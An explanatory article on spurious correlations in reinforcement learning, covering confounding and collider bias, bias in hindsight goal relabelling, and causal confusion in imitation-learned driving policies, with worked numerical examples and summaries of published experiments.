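# Spurious correlations in reinforcement learning: the main types and why they mislead learned policies

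## What is a spurious correlation, and why does it matter to an agent that acts?

A spurious correlation is a statistical association between two quantities that is not due to one causing the other. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) gives the example of a rooster that crows before every sunrise. Someone can use the crowing to predict the sunrise until they move to a place without roosters. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make decisions from the rewards that follow them. Its whole pattern of behaviour can depend on a spurious correlation, so it may do well while the correlation lasts and fail badly once it breaks.

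The term has two slightly different definitions. *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), calls a correlation spurious when two variables look causally related but are not. *Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), calls a correlation spurious when we should not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. These definitions mostly cover the same cases, but a correlation between two variables with no causal link can also last indefinitely, and relying on it for prediction does harm only when it stops holding.

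### The terms of reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning problem has an agent and an environment that interact in steps. At step t the environment is in a state s_t. The agent chooses an action a_t and receives a number r_t, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. Often the agent sees only part of the state, for instance a camera image. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, in symbols π(a | s), and in current work this is usually a neural network. What the agent should maximise is the return, which adds up the rewards still to come and gives later ones less weight:

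G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. An agent with the Q of the best policy could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

Methods differ in where their data come from. In online learning, the agent gathers its own data by acting in the environment while it learns. In offline learning, it learns from a fixed dataset that another policy (the behaviour policy, human or machine) produced, and it cannot try actions itself. In imitation learning, it receives an expert's states and actions, often without rewards, and learns to reproduce the actions. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state.

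### Correlation, causation and the do-operator

Causal inference represents quantities as nodes in a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Deng and colleagues describe three building blocks of larger graphs.

- In a **chain**, A → B → C, one thing causes another through an intermediate. Eating fruit raises a sailor's intake of vitamin C, which prevents scurvy. Fruit and scurvy correlate, and the correlation is causal, though indirect.
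- In a **fork**, A ← B → C, one quantity causes two others. B is then a confounder, and A and C correlate even if neither affects the other. A recommender system shows popular items often and users click on popular items often, so exposure and clicks correlate through popularity.
- In a **collider**, A → B ← C, two quantities have a common effect. A and C may be quite independent in general and still correlate in data that someone selected by B. A user may click on an item because it suits her taste or because it is popular. In a log that holds only clicks, the items that do not suit her will mostly be popular ones, and so taste and popularity correlate negatively there.

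Correlation alone is not enough to distinguish a chain from a fork. In both, A and C correlate, and the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of B.

P(reward | action) describes the rewards in cases where the action happened to occur, while P(reward | do(action)) describes the rewards that would follow if someone set the action in every case, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. In the causal graph, do(action) deletes the arrows pointing into the action and leaves the rest unchanged.

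*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who prescribes an expensive treatment to very ill patients and a cheap one to fairly healthy patients, although both work equally well. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half the patients are severe cases, of whom 20% recover on either treatment, and half are mild cases, of whom 80% recover. The doctor prescribes the expensive treatment to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Among patients on the expensive treatment, 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26% recover, compared with 74% of those on the cheap one. Anyone who concluded from these records that the cheap treatment is better by 48 percentage points would be wrong, because half of all patients recover under either do(expensive) or do(cheap).

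The false difference comes from a backdoor path, which is a path between action and outcome that starts with an arrow into the action. Here it runs treatment ← severity → recovery. If the records include severity, an analyst can block the path by comparing patients of equal severity x and then averaging over the whole population:

P(r | do(a)) = Σ_x P(r | a, x) P(x).

This is the backdoor adjustment, and it gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50% for either treatment. Adjusting for every variable is not safe, because adjusting for a collider opens a path that was closed.

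An agent that acts for itself sets its own actions, so Deng and colleagues treat a policy as a kind of intervention. But the agent does not set the values of the state features it uses to choose those actions, and one of these features can be spuriously correlated with the right action.

### Why training can prefer the wrong feature

A nuisance feature is an input that correlates with the right action or the reward in training but has no causal effect on either. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction by dividing the state into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part has useful correlations in training but becomes noise when the policy is deployed. A constructed example shows why training need not find the core part, even though that is the part that matters.

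Suppose an agent has two possible actions at each step, one of which is right, and each is right equally often. The agent sees two features. The causal feature affects which action is right, but its measurement is noisy, so a policy that follows it chooses correctly 90% of the time. The nuisance feature, say the background colour, indicates the right action in 95% of training cases. A policy that follows the colour makes half as many mistakes in training as one that follows the causal feature, so a method that selects policies by training performance will select the colour policy.

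Giving the agent both features does not help. If their errors are independent, the colour is right about 2.1 times as often as the causal feature when the two disagree (0.95 × 0.10 against 0.05 × 0.90). The best policy in training therefore follows the colour alone.

Now suppose the task requires ten independent correct choices, and the background changes so that colour matches the correct action only half the time.

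| Policy follows | Right per choice, training | Right per choice, after the change | All ten right, training | All ten right, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance feature | 95% | 50% | about 60% | about 0.1% |
| Causal feature | 90% | 90% | about 35% | about 35% |

This change is a distribution shift, which means that the data a policy receives in use follow a different probability distribution from its training data. A shift in the inputs alone, as when situations that were rare in training become common, is usually called covariate shift. In the example, the relation between the inputs and the right action also shifts.

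Including some data from the changed environment in the training set would have altered the outcome. If a share q of the training cases had come from that environment, colour would have been right in 0.95 − 0.45q of them, which falls below 90% once q passes one ninth. The ranking of the two features therefore depends on the dataset, which in reinforcement learning depends on the policy that collected it. Volodin and colleagues analyse a small environment that isolates this effect. Two routes lead to the same reward, a short one and a long one that requires the same action n times in a row. One feature predicts the reward on both routes but fails with some small probability. The other is perfectly reliable on the short route and useless on the long one. A policy that acts at random completes the long route with a probability of the order of 1/2ⁿ, so for large n a model fitted to its data relies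 on the feature that works only on the short route. A model fitted to data from a policy that deliberately takes the long route relies on the feature that works on both.

Trained networks show the same preference. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was below five. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test cases. A network trained to minimise its average error reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the test, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. A network trained on the same images in grey reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test. This test is harsher than the ten-choice example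 because the colour usually indicates the wrong label, whereas the background in that example only became uninformative.

A training method can work correctly and still produce a policy that relies on spurious associations. Kaddour and colleagues call this reliance "a feature, not a bug", since it would be wasteful to leave a predictive association unused when nothing in the training objective discourages its use. The data contain no information that the association will break.

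### What acting adds

A policy's actions change what it observes next, whereas a classifier that mislabels an image because it relies on colour sees the same next image regardless. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) point out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that ordinary supervised learning can often ignore the distinction between causes and mere correlates, because training and test data come from the same distribution and so the correlates still hold. A cloned policy can no longer rely on this as soon as it takes control, even if nothing in the outside world has changed, because the states it meets now result from its own actions rather than those of the expert, which produced the states in its training data.

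Acting also creates nuisance features, because actions leave traces in later observations. Braking, for example, turns on a light on the dashboard. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how this can create a feedback loop. If the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly in the expert's data, a policy trained on those data may learn to repeat its previous action, so that one mistake leads to another. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) notes that in online learning, an agent's policy influences both its past and future observations. This feedback can tie what the agent learns to the paths it usually takes.

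Errors also accumulate. The ten-choice example multiplies them but treats them as independent, which is optimistic. Suppose a cloned policy departs from the expert with probability ε per step while it stays in familiar states. If it could recover from each error at once, it would make about Tε errors over T steps. But if an error takes it into states the expert never demonstrated, it may keep erring for all the remaining steps. Since the first error can come at any step, the expected total then grows with T². Spencer and colleagues cite a bound of T²ε on the extra cost relative to the expert. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that bound is 10 errors, compared with about 0.1 if the policy recovers at once. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake, and constructs a case in which a learner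 with only the expert's data cannot avoid it.

These are worst cases and may not describe a typical task. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behavioural cloning did very well on the benchmarks common at the time, which they took as evidence that the benchmarks were too simple to capture the problem. But a nuisance feature moves a task closer to the worst case, because when the feature stops being informative, it is uninformative at every step. If the policy's own actions also affect the feature, each error makes the next more likely.

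The training score does not show which feature a policy uses. This is true of classifiers too, but a classifier that follows the wrong cue gives wrong answers once the cue misleads it, whereas an agent can act on a wrong cue and still finish the task. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The agents could search the web or run Python code, and the reward depended only on the final answer. In one version, the researchers put a tag resembling a web-index label in front of every factual question, where search is useful, and never in front of a mathematics problem. They then tested the agent on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test set, with and without the tag. It searched the web on 40.1% of the problems with the tag and 0.9% without, but its accuracy was nearly the same, at 83.0%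 with the tag and 84.4% without.

Accuracy held up less well when the cue was an instruction about answer format. The agent solved 81.6% of the problems with the cue and 93.4% of the same problems without it, although the cue raised its searches by only 9.5 percentage points. The experiment shows that such a habit can persist when the reward is for correct answers, but because the cues were artificial, it does not show how often this happens in ordinary training. Yang and colleagues detected the habit by comparing the same question with and without the cue, which requires some idea of which cue to remove.

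## What kinds of spurious correlation arise in reinforcement learning?

Researchers have to suspect a misleading cue before they can remove it, so it helps to know where spurious correlations usually come from. Deng and colleagues sort these correlations by the causal structure that produces them, while *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) sorts them by the parts of the state that correlate. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* instead sorts methods by the stage of learning at which they use causal knowledge. The same correlation can therefore have a place in all three schemes.

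### Common causes and common effects

Deng and colleagues trace spurious correlations to two structures. The first is a fork, in which an unobserved confounder influences two variables and produces confounding bias. In their tweet-ranking example, gender icons in a tweet correlate with its number of likes because the topic influences both the choice of icon and the audience, so changing the icon would usually not affect the likes. The second is a collider, in which two variables influence a common effect. It produces selection bias when the data contain only cases with a particular value of that effect. They also use "selection bias" more loosely, for any sample that does not represent the population of interest. For instance, a drug trial that recruits from only one hospital may have a biased sample because the hospital's patients may differ from other patients in wealth and social status.

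The recommender system described earlier contains both structures. Popularity confounds the relationship between exposure in one round and clicks in the next. (Within a single round, exposure does cause clicks, since users can't click on items they can't see.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all items are popular. In round one, the system shows 80% of the popular items and 20% of the unpopular ones. In round two, it shows everything, and the user clicks on 30% of the popular items and 10% of the unpopular ones, regardless of what she saw in round one. Of the items shown in round one, 80% are popular, so 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% of them get a click in round two. Of the items not shown in round one, only 14% do. Showing an item in round one seems to nearly double its chance of a click in round two, although it has no effect. The difference disappears when popular items are compared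 only with each other, since 30% of them get a click whether or not they were shown in round one.

The collider is the click. Suppose that a user likes half of all items, that half of all items are popular, and that her liking an item is independent of its popularity. Each of the four combinations then makes up a quarter of the items. She clicks on an item if she likes it or it is popular.

| | Popular item | Unpopular item |
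|---|---|---|
| **User likes it** | click | click |
| **User does not like it** | click | no click |

A log of clicks contains every combination of taste and popularity except unpopular items that the user dislikes. In that log, the user likes 50% of the popular items and 100% of the unpopular ones, because the user clicks an unpopular item only if they like it. The correlation between taste and popularity is zero over all items and −0.5 over the clicked ones, and the difference comes entirely from excluding the unclicked items.

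If a system learned from this log that unpopular items suit the user better, it would favour them and then find that she likes only half. Deng and colleagues warn of the opposite outcome, in which the system recommends only popular items and encloses users in a filter bubble. That would happen with the same numbers if the system counted every click as a sign of taste. Popular items get a click every time and unpopular ones half the time, so the popular ones look twice as good, although the user likes half of each. Popularity does cause clicks here, so favouring popular items is a mistake only if the system uses clicks to measure what the user likes, and not if clicks are its only aim.

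Research has concentrated on confounding. The table of methods in Deng and colleagues' survey lists sixteen works on confounding and two on selection bias. One reason they give is that an agent is usually trained and tested in the same environment, so researchers seldom worry about whether its data are representative. But the choice of algorithm can make the data unrepresentative even then, and one of the two works on selection bias concerns such a case.

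### Selection by hindsight

In multi-goal reinforcement learning, one agent learns to reach any of many goals. A robot arm, for example, might have to move a block to whatever position the user names. The policy π(a | s, g) takes both the state s and the goal g as inputs. The agent receives a reward only when it comes within a small distance ε of the goal, which almost never happens early in training. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, note that in a noisy environment with n dimensions, the chance of hitting a given goal shrinks in proportion to εⁿ. With six dimensions, halving ε makes success 64 times rarer. In their six-dimensional experiment, a standard method that used only rewards for the intended goal could no longer learn.

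Hindsight experience replay avoids this by relabelling goals. If the agent aimed for g but reached g′, the method also trains on the episode as though g′ had been the goal. The failed attempt at g then counts as a success at reaching g′, so the agent receives rewards from the start of training.

*Addressing Hindsight Bias in Multigoal Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that replacing the goal changes how likely the recorded transitions were. The relabelling method assumes that this likelihood stays the same, so the agent optimises a biased objective. Deng and colleagues class this as selection bias, because the relabelled goals are the ones the agent happened to reach and may not resemble the ones it will have to reach. The agent can learn to predict high rewards for repeating the decisions of a failed episode.

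Blier and Ollivier construct a case in which hindsight replay fails badly. They take any finite environment and add an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. They prove that hindsight replay overestimates the value of this action for every goal, from every state in which the agent is not yet frozen. In their experiments, the agent learned to always choose this action.

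A simplified count shows how large the error can be. Suppose an agent makes 20,000 random jumps on a board of 100 squares, and each jump has a randomly drawn goal. In the training data, half of the jumps keep their original goal, and the other half have it replaced with the square where the agent landed.

- Of the 10,000 jumps with their original goal, about 100 aimed at this square, and about 1 of those landed on it.
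- Of the 10,000 relabelled jumps, about 100 landed on this square, and all of them count as successes.

The agent has about 200 examples of jumping with this square as the goal, and 101 of them succeeded, so it estimates a success rate of 50.5% when the true rate is 1%. An error of this size can change the agent's choice. Suppose it could also walk to the goal reliably in 20 steps, that it earns a reward of 1 on arrival, and that γ = 0.95. The walk is worth 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The jump takes one step and appears to be worth 0.505 × 0.95, or about 0.48, so the agent jumps, even though the jump's true value is below 0.01.

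This is collider bias again. The landing square is a common effect of the action and of luck, and a relabelled jump enters the data for a given square only if it landed there. Within those data, the effects of luck look like effects of the action. The bias should therefore vanish when luck plays no part, and Blier and Ollivier also prove that hindsight replay is unbiased if the state and action fully determine the next state and every goal is reachable from every starting point. Deng and colleagues do not mention this condition, which matters in practice because many simulated control and robotics tasks are deterministic, and hindsight replay is known to work well on them.

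Corrected versions of the method provide a partial test of the theory. *USHER* (2022) uses importance sampling to reweight the training examples and undo the effect of the selection. This correction led to higher success rates in a range of stochastic environments, where the theory predicts a bias. Bai and colleagues report that their own corrected version outperformed several leading methods on difficult robotics tasks. This result is harder to interpret because, if those tasks were close to deterministic, there should have been little bias of this kind to correct. However, the proof concerns the average update, and *USHER* leaves open whether hindsight replay is also biased when the agent has only a finite sample.

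### Which parts of the state correlate

Ding and colleagues classify spurious correlations by whether the correlated parts of the state matter to the task. A distraction correlation links a relevant part to an irrelevant one. In one of their simulated driving tasks, the number of vehicles on the road correlates with whether it is day or night. A composition correlation links two relevant parts. In one of their robot tasks, the arm has to open a door, and in training the door's position correlates with that of its handle.

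A good policy can safely ignore the irrelevant feature in a distraction correlation, but in a composition correlation it needs both features and has to learn to use them in combinations that were rare or absent in training. The same pair of features can change category when the task changes. For example, daylight is irrelevant to how a car should steer through traffic but relevant to whether it should turn on its headlights.

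Confounding and selection can each produce both distraction and composition correlations. Ding and colleagues consider only confounding, since they define a spurious correlation as one between two variables that have a common cause and no direct causal link. Suppose, as an example of selection, that an engineer trains a driving policy on clips that a reviewer flagged for showing either an obstacle or a spectacular sunset. Every flagged clip without a sunset shows an obstacle, so a plain sky predicts an obstacle, which is a distraction correlation. If the engineer instead keeps only clips of hard braking, and the cause was always either a wet road or another car cutting in, then in the training data a dry road predicts a car cutting in. This is a composition correlation, because the road surface and the other car both matter to a driver. Neither correlation would count as spurious under the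 definition in *Seeing is not Believing*, because neither pair of variables has a common cause.

### Where causal knowledge enters the method

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* groups the research into five families:

- representation learning, which looks for features that keep their relation to the reward across environments;
- counterfactual methods, which estimate what another action would have led to in the same episode;
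- offline learning from data that may be confounded;
- transfer to new environments;
- explanation of an agent's decisions.

This is a classification of remedies, and a single correlation could belong to several families. The accompanying experiments are closer to a classification of causes because each isolates one difficulty.

In the experiment on nuisance features, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The standard agent received four physical measurements and eight extra inputs, which encoded the right action during training but were noise in the test. Its average return was 416 in training conditions and 15 in the test. An agent that received only the four measurements averaged 500 in both. The researchers chose which inputs to withhold, so the comparison shows how much the extra inputs hurt performance, but not that an agent could identify them on its own.

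In a second experiment, a hidden variable U, redrawn each episode, determined the best way to act, and the agent saw only noisy hints about it. Averaged over four small environments, including a card game and a grid to cross, a standard agent scored 74.7, an agent that knew U scored 98.6, and an agent that inferred U from the episode so far scored 98.7. In a third experiment, on logged data, a policy that ignored a noisy indicator of the hidden variable earned a mean reward of 0.43, while one that used the indicator earned 0.71.

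Removing inputs fixed the first failure, while adding information fixed the other two, so an engineer who knew only that a policy had "learned a spurious correlation" would not know which to try.

The second experiment also shows how loosely researchers use the word "confounder". *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* calls U a confounder, but according to the survey's own equations, a hidden variable biases the estimated effect of an action only if the action carries information about it beyond what the state provides, that is, if P(u | s, a) ≠ P(u | s). The standard agent chose its actions from the current observation alone, so the two probabilities were equal and U did not bias the estimate. The agent had difficulty because it could not see U and did not remember the earlier hints, which is a problem of partial observation.

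### The correlations by what they link

For someone trying to diagnose a policy, the most practical question is often what correlates with what.

| What correlates | Source of the link | Example | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuisance feature and the expert's action | The expert's earlier action leaves a trace, and the situation that prompted it continues | A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes | The learned policy takes control, and the trace now depends on its own actions |
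| A logged action and its outcome | Whoever chose the action had a reason that also affects the outcome, and the log omits it | Doctors treat patients more aggressively when they look frail | A new policy chooses the action without that reason |
| The learned policy and the error in its estimated value | The learner picks the option with the highest estimate, and estimates from few cases have large errors | A rarely tried action happened to turn out well | The policy takes the action often enough to get its true average return |
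| One state feature and another | A common cause outside the observed state, or selection of the data | Traffic is heavy by day and light at night | A special event fills the roads at night |
| A cue and the reward | The training tasks always put the two together | A coin always lies at the end of a game level | Someone places the coin elsewhere |
| Observations along the agent's own path | The agent keeps taking the same route, so one observation implies another | An agent always enters a room by the same door, and so always finds the exit on its left | A detour or a new starting point |

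The rows overlap, since the light and the obstacle ahead are both features of the state, as are the door an agent enters by and the side where it finds the exit. These examples have their own rows because the expert's or the agent's behaviour creates the correlation, so a change in behaviour can break it even if the outside world stays the same. The correlation between daylight and traffic breaks only when something changes in the city.

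### Where the classifications disagree

The two surveys use "spurious correlation" for largely different things. Deng and colleagues discuss most work on irrelevant inputs, such as background colour, under generalisation, and reserve their chapter on spurious correlations mainly for hidden common causes. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* presents spurious correlations as the problem that representation learning addresses by discarding irrelevant inputs, and treats hidden common causes mainly under offline learning, though it also describes the link that a hidden common cause creates between actions and outcomes as spurious. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. A hidden common cause can be treated as a feature of the environment that varies, and a policy that copes with the variation tends to be less sensitive to the spurious correlation.

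Estimation error is the hardest case to classify. Deng and colleagues treat it as selection bias because the return observed in a dataset is a common effect of the true return and of uncertainty. A learner that prefers high observed returns selects on that common effect, so it tends to pick options whose estimates are uncertain. This fits the collider structure, but the correlation is between a decision and the learner's uncertainty and involves no feature of the state, so it is neither a distraction nor a composition correlation. The policy can also perform worse than expected even if the environment does not change. More data of the same kind would reduce estimation error, but if a log omits the reason for an action, more of the same data would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

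Cues that accompany reward are harder to classify. Deng and colleagues give the example of a recommender trained in an environment where the items users click consistently have clickbait wording. The system may learn to select items by their wording, and fail when the wording no longer predicts clicks. Deng and colleagues do not assign this example to either of their two structures. Calling the designer of the training environment a common cause of the cue and the reward would make almost any regularity in a training set count as confounding. Correlations can also arise by coincidence in a small dataset, without a common cause or selection.

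Correlations along the agent's own path fit the fork only if the policy counts as the common cause. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* calls this case policy confounding and says it arises even without hidden variables. The brake light raises a similar problem. It fits the fork because an obstacle makes the driver brake at one moment, which turns on the light, and keep braking at the next. But the camera may see the obstacle, whereas confounding bias, as Deng and colleagues define it, involves an unobserved common cause. A policy can learn to follow the light even when the obstacle is among its inputs.

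## Why does a brake light mislead a driver trained by imitation?

De Haan and colleagues explain causal confusion with two imagined drivers, both neural networks trained by behavioural cloning. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both learn to predict the expert's actions with little error, but only the driver with the masked dashboard does well on the road, because the other has learned to brake only when the light is on. The driver with more information performs worse, which De Haan and colleagues look for as a symptom of causal confusion.

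### Which variable is the common cause?

Let H stand for a hazard on the road, B for braking by the expert and L for the light, with the time step as a subscript. The light at step t shows whether the expert braked at step t − 1, so the causal graph has two branches:

H_(t−1) → B_(t−1) → L_t

H_(t−1) → H_t → B_t

This is the fork described earlier, with the persisting hazard as the confounder and the light as a nuisance feature. The causal graph has no arrow from the light to braking, so switching the light on by hand would not make the expert brake.

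*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) both call the brake light the confounding variable, but shortly afterwards model the hazard as the hidden confounder. Only the hazard fits the definition, since the light does not cause the braking. Calling the hazard "hidden" is also doubtful, since the 2025 paper describes the driver's input as a full view of the dashboard and the road. De Haan and colleagues use "confounder" for the whole previous state together with the previous action, which agrees with the graph above because the previous state includes the hazard.

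### A worked example

Suppose a hazard appears with probability 0.02 at each step when the road is clear, and an existing hazard lasts to the next step with probability 0.95. The expert brakes exactly when there is a hazard. Over a long drive, hazards must begin as often as they end, so the share p of steps with a hazard satisfies 0.02(1 − p) = 0.05p. This gives p = 2/7, or 28.6%.

A policy that copies the light repeats the expert's previous action. It matches the expert on 95% of the steps that follow a hazard and 98% of the steps that follow a clear road:

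2/7 × 0.95 + 5/7 × 0.98 = 97.1%.

A policy that brakes only when the brake light is on makes about 29 errors in 1,000 steps of demonstration, half when a hazard begins and half when one ends. But when the policy drives, the light shows the policy's own previous action. If it starts without braking, the light stays off and it never brakes, so it gets every hazard step wrong. Its error rate rises from 2.9% to 28.6%, although the road is no more dangerous. If it starts with the brake on, it never stops braking.

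In do-operator notation, P(brake | light on) is 0.95, while P(brake | do(light on)) is 0.286, the same as with the light off.

A driver who can also see the road may make the same mistake, just as the agent that saw both the causal feature and the background colour did best in training by following the colour alone. Suppose the network reads the road correctly on 90% of steps, with independent errors. When the light is off, the odds of a hazard are 1 to 49, and a hazard reading raises them only to 9 to 49, so it is probably a false alarm. When the light is on, the odds are 19 to 1, and a clear reading lowers them only to 19 to 9. The best policy in training therefore ignores the road. With the light off, it would brake in response to a hazard reading only if its readings were correct more than 98% of the time.

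### The experiments with the previous action

De Haan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained an expert on each task by reinforcement learning, recorded its behaviour, and cloned it under two conditions. In the "confounded" condition, the input included the expert's previous action, which corresponded to the brake light. This was an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper, and a symbol drawn on the screen in the games. In the "original" condition, random noise replaced the extra number and the game screens had no symbol. Both conditions used the same networks and demonstrations.

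Clones trained without the previous action approached the expert's scores as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. Both groups predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error, so a poor fit does not explain the gap. In Pong, the clones that saw the previous action predicted the expert better but played worse.

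These cues were artificial, so the experiments show that a trace of the previous action can do harm, but not how often ordinary inputs contain one. De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from a more natural case, a driving study by Wang, Devin and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The study compared two clones, only one of which saw the recent path of its own car.

| | With path history | Without path history |
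|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The clone with the history again predicted the expert better but drove worse. However, the results varied widely, with a reported spread of 5.72 around the 6.49 collisions.

One comparison suggests that the harm comes from handing control from the expert to the imitator. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) lets the imitator act during training and adjusts it until its trajectories resemble the expert's. De Haan and colleagues trained GAIL with and without the previous action as an input and found no significant difference. A policy that repeated its own previous action would have produced trajectories unlike the expert's during training, so GAIL could correct it then.

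### Finding the causes by intervention

A statistical test on the demonstrations may not be enough to find the nuisance feature. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. The two true causes of the expert's action shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits with it, and the nuisance feature shared 0.654, more than one of the causes. A standard test measures how much each input adds once the previous state and action are known. The three values then fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, so the test would have rejected the true causes too. This happens because the previous state and action fully determine the car's next position and speed, so these add no new information.

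Their own method intervenes instead:

1. Each of the n inputs either is or is not a cause of the expert's action. This gives 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs, each of which is a list G of n ones and zeros.
2. A single network learns a policy for every graph. For each training example, the method draws a random G, sets the inputs marked zero to zero, and gives the network the result together with G.
3. The method then compares the policies. In expert-query mode, it finds states where they disagree most and asks the expert what to do there. In policy-execution mode, it lets one policy at a time control a whole episode and records the total reward.
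4. It fits a score to these results with one weight per input, uses the score to choose which graphs to try next, and finally keeps the graph with the highest score.

In the worked example, a policy that uses only the light would be right on 97% of training steps, compared with 90% for a policy that uses only the road. The ranking would reverse if each policy controlled the car in an episode that started without braking. The light policy would then be right on 71% of steps, and the road policy still on 90%.

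For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Thirty inputs allow more than a billion graphs, but the score has only 31 coefficients to fit because they assumed that each input adds to or subtracts from the score independently of the others.

In policy-execution mode, the method identified the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper and came close to the original condition after tens of episodes. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. In Pong and UpNDown, the method matched a clone that used the same kind of compressed images without the symbol. Expert queries also helped in MountainCar and Hopper, compared with DAgger, a standard method in which the learner acts, the expert labels the states it reaches, and the learner retrains on all the data. DAgger needed hundreds of labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper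 to reach similar rewards. But expert queries did not work in the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

The method also depends on inputs that keep causes and nuisance features apart. When de Haan and colleagues rotated the MountainCar inputs so that each number mixed several quantities, the reward was −145 instead of −137 after 30 episodes, and −165 instead of −140 after 20 expert queries. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) objects that the method's complexity grows exponentially with the number of features. The simple score makes the search much more efficient, but the network still has to learn policies for exponentially many input subsets.

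### Copycats and cars that will not start

Even without a dashboard light, a policy can infer the expert's previous action by comparing the last two camera frames. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts every step of this demonstration correctly except the one where the expert starts to accelerate. The researchers call this the copycat problem, and expect it when the expert's actions correlate strongly over time and past actions are easy to recover from past observations.

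To test this, they trained clones to imitate experts on six simulated robot tasks using the last two observations, then trained another network to predict each action from the previous nine. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts' in every task. In Hopper, the prediction error for the clone was one-eighth of the expert's. More predictable clones tended to earn lower rewards, and some clones in HalfCheetah, a task with a running robot, never started to move.

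Wen and colleagues could not simply remove the earlier observation, because they had given the learner only the positions of the robot's joints, and it needed two observations to work out their speed. Instead, they train a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features and the next action, and they train the policy to produce features that make this prediction fail. This removes from the features only the information about the previous action that the next action does not already provide. The table gives the average reward per episode in three of the six tasks.

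| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from the latest observation | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Cloning from the last two observations | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Method of de Haan and colleagues | 145 | 474 | 714 |
| Method of Wen and colleagues | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 100 queries | 978 | 701 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

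Including the earlier observation improved plain cloning in five of the six tasks. Extra information can therefore help a clone even when it reveals the previous action, because what it adds about the current state can outweigh the harm.

De Haan and colleagues' method scored below plain cloning from two observations in all four tasks where it could run. Wen and colleagues suggest it failed to separate the inputs into causes and nuisance features, the same weakness that appeared in the rotated MountainCar test.

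Their results also show that prediction error can be a poor guide to reward. In Hopper, a version of their method had about ten times the prediction error of plain cloning on held-out demonstrations but earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293).

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar failure in CARLA, a driving simulator. The policy received one camera image and the car's speed. In the demonstrations, a car standing still, for instance at a red light, nearly always stays still at the next step. The policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stopped too often and had trouble starting again. The paper calls this the inertia problem. Unlike the dashboard light, speed is an input that a driver needs, so removing it is not a good solution.

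They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. With more data, a larger percentage of episodes failed because the car stood still. In most conditions, the policies trained on only 10 hours performed best. Their explanation is that most driving is routine, so further hours add many ordinary steps but few new situations. The success rate also varied considerably with the random seed.

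Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem. This encourages the network to use visual signs of whether the car should be moving. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to start.

### Is it really a causal problem?

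Spencer and colleagues accept that such failures occur but reject confounding as the explanation. They define confounding as a difference between P(action | state) and P(action | do(state)), and argue that there was no such difference in de Haan and colleagues' experiments because the learner observed all the variables. On their account, the learner makes some errors because it has too little data or a network that cannot represent the expert's policy, and the feedback loop described earlier turns those errors into covariate shift.

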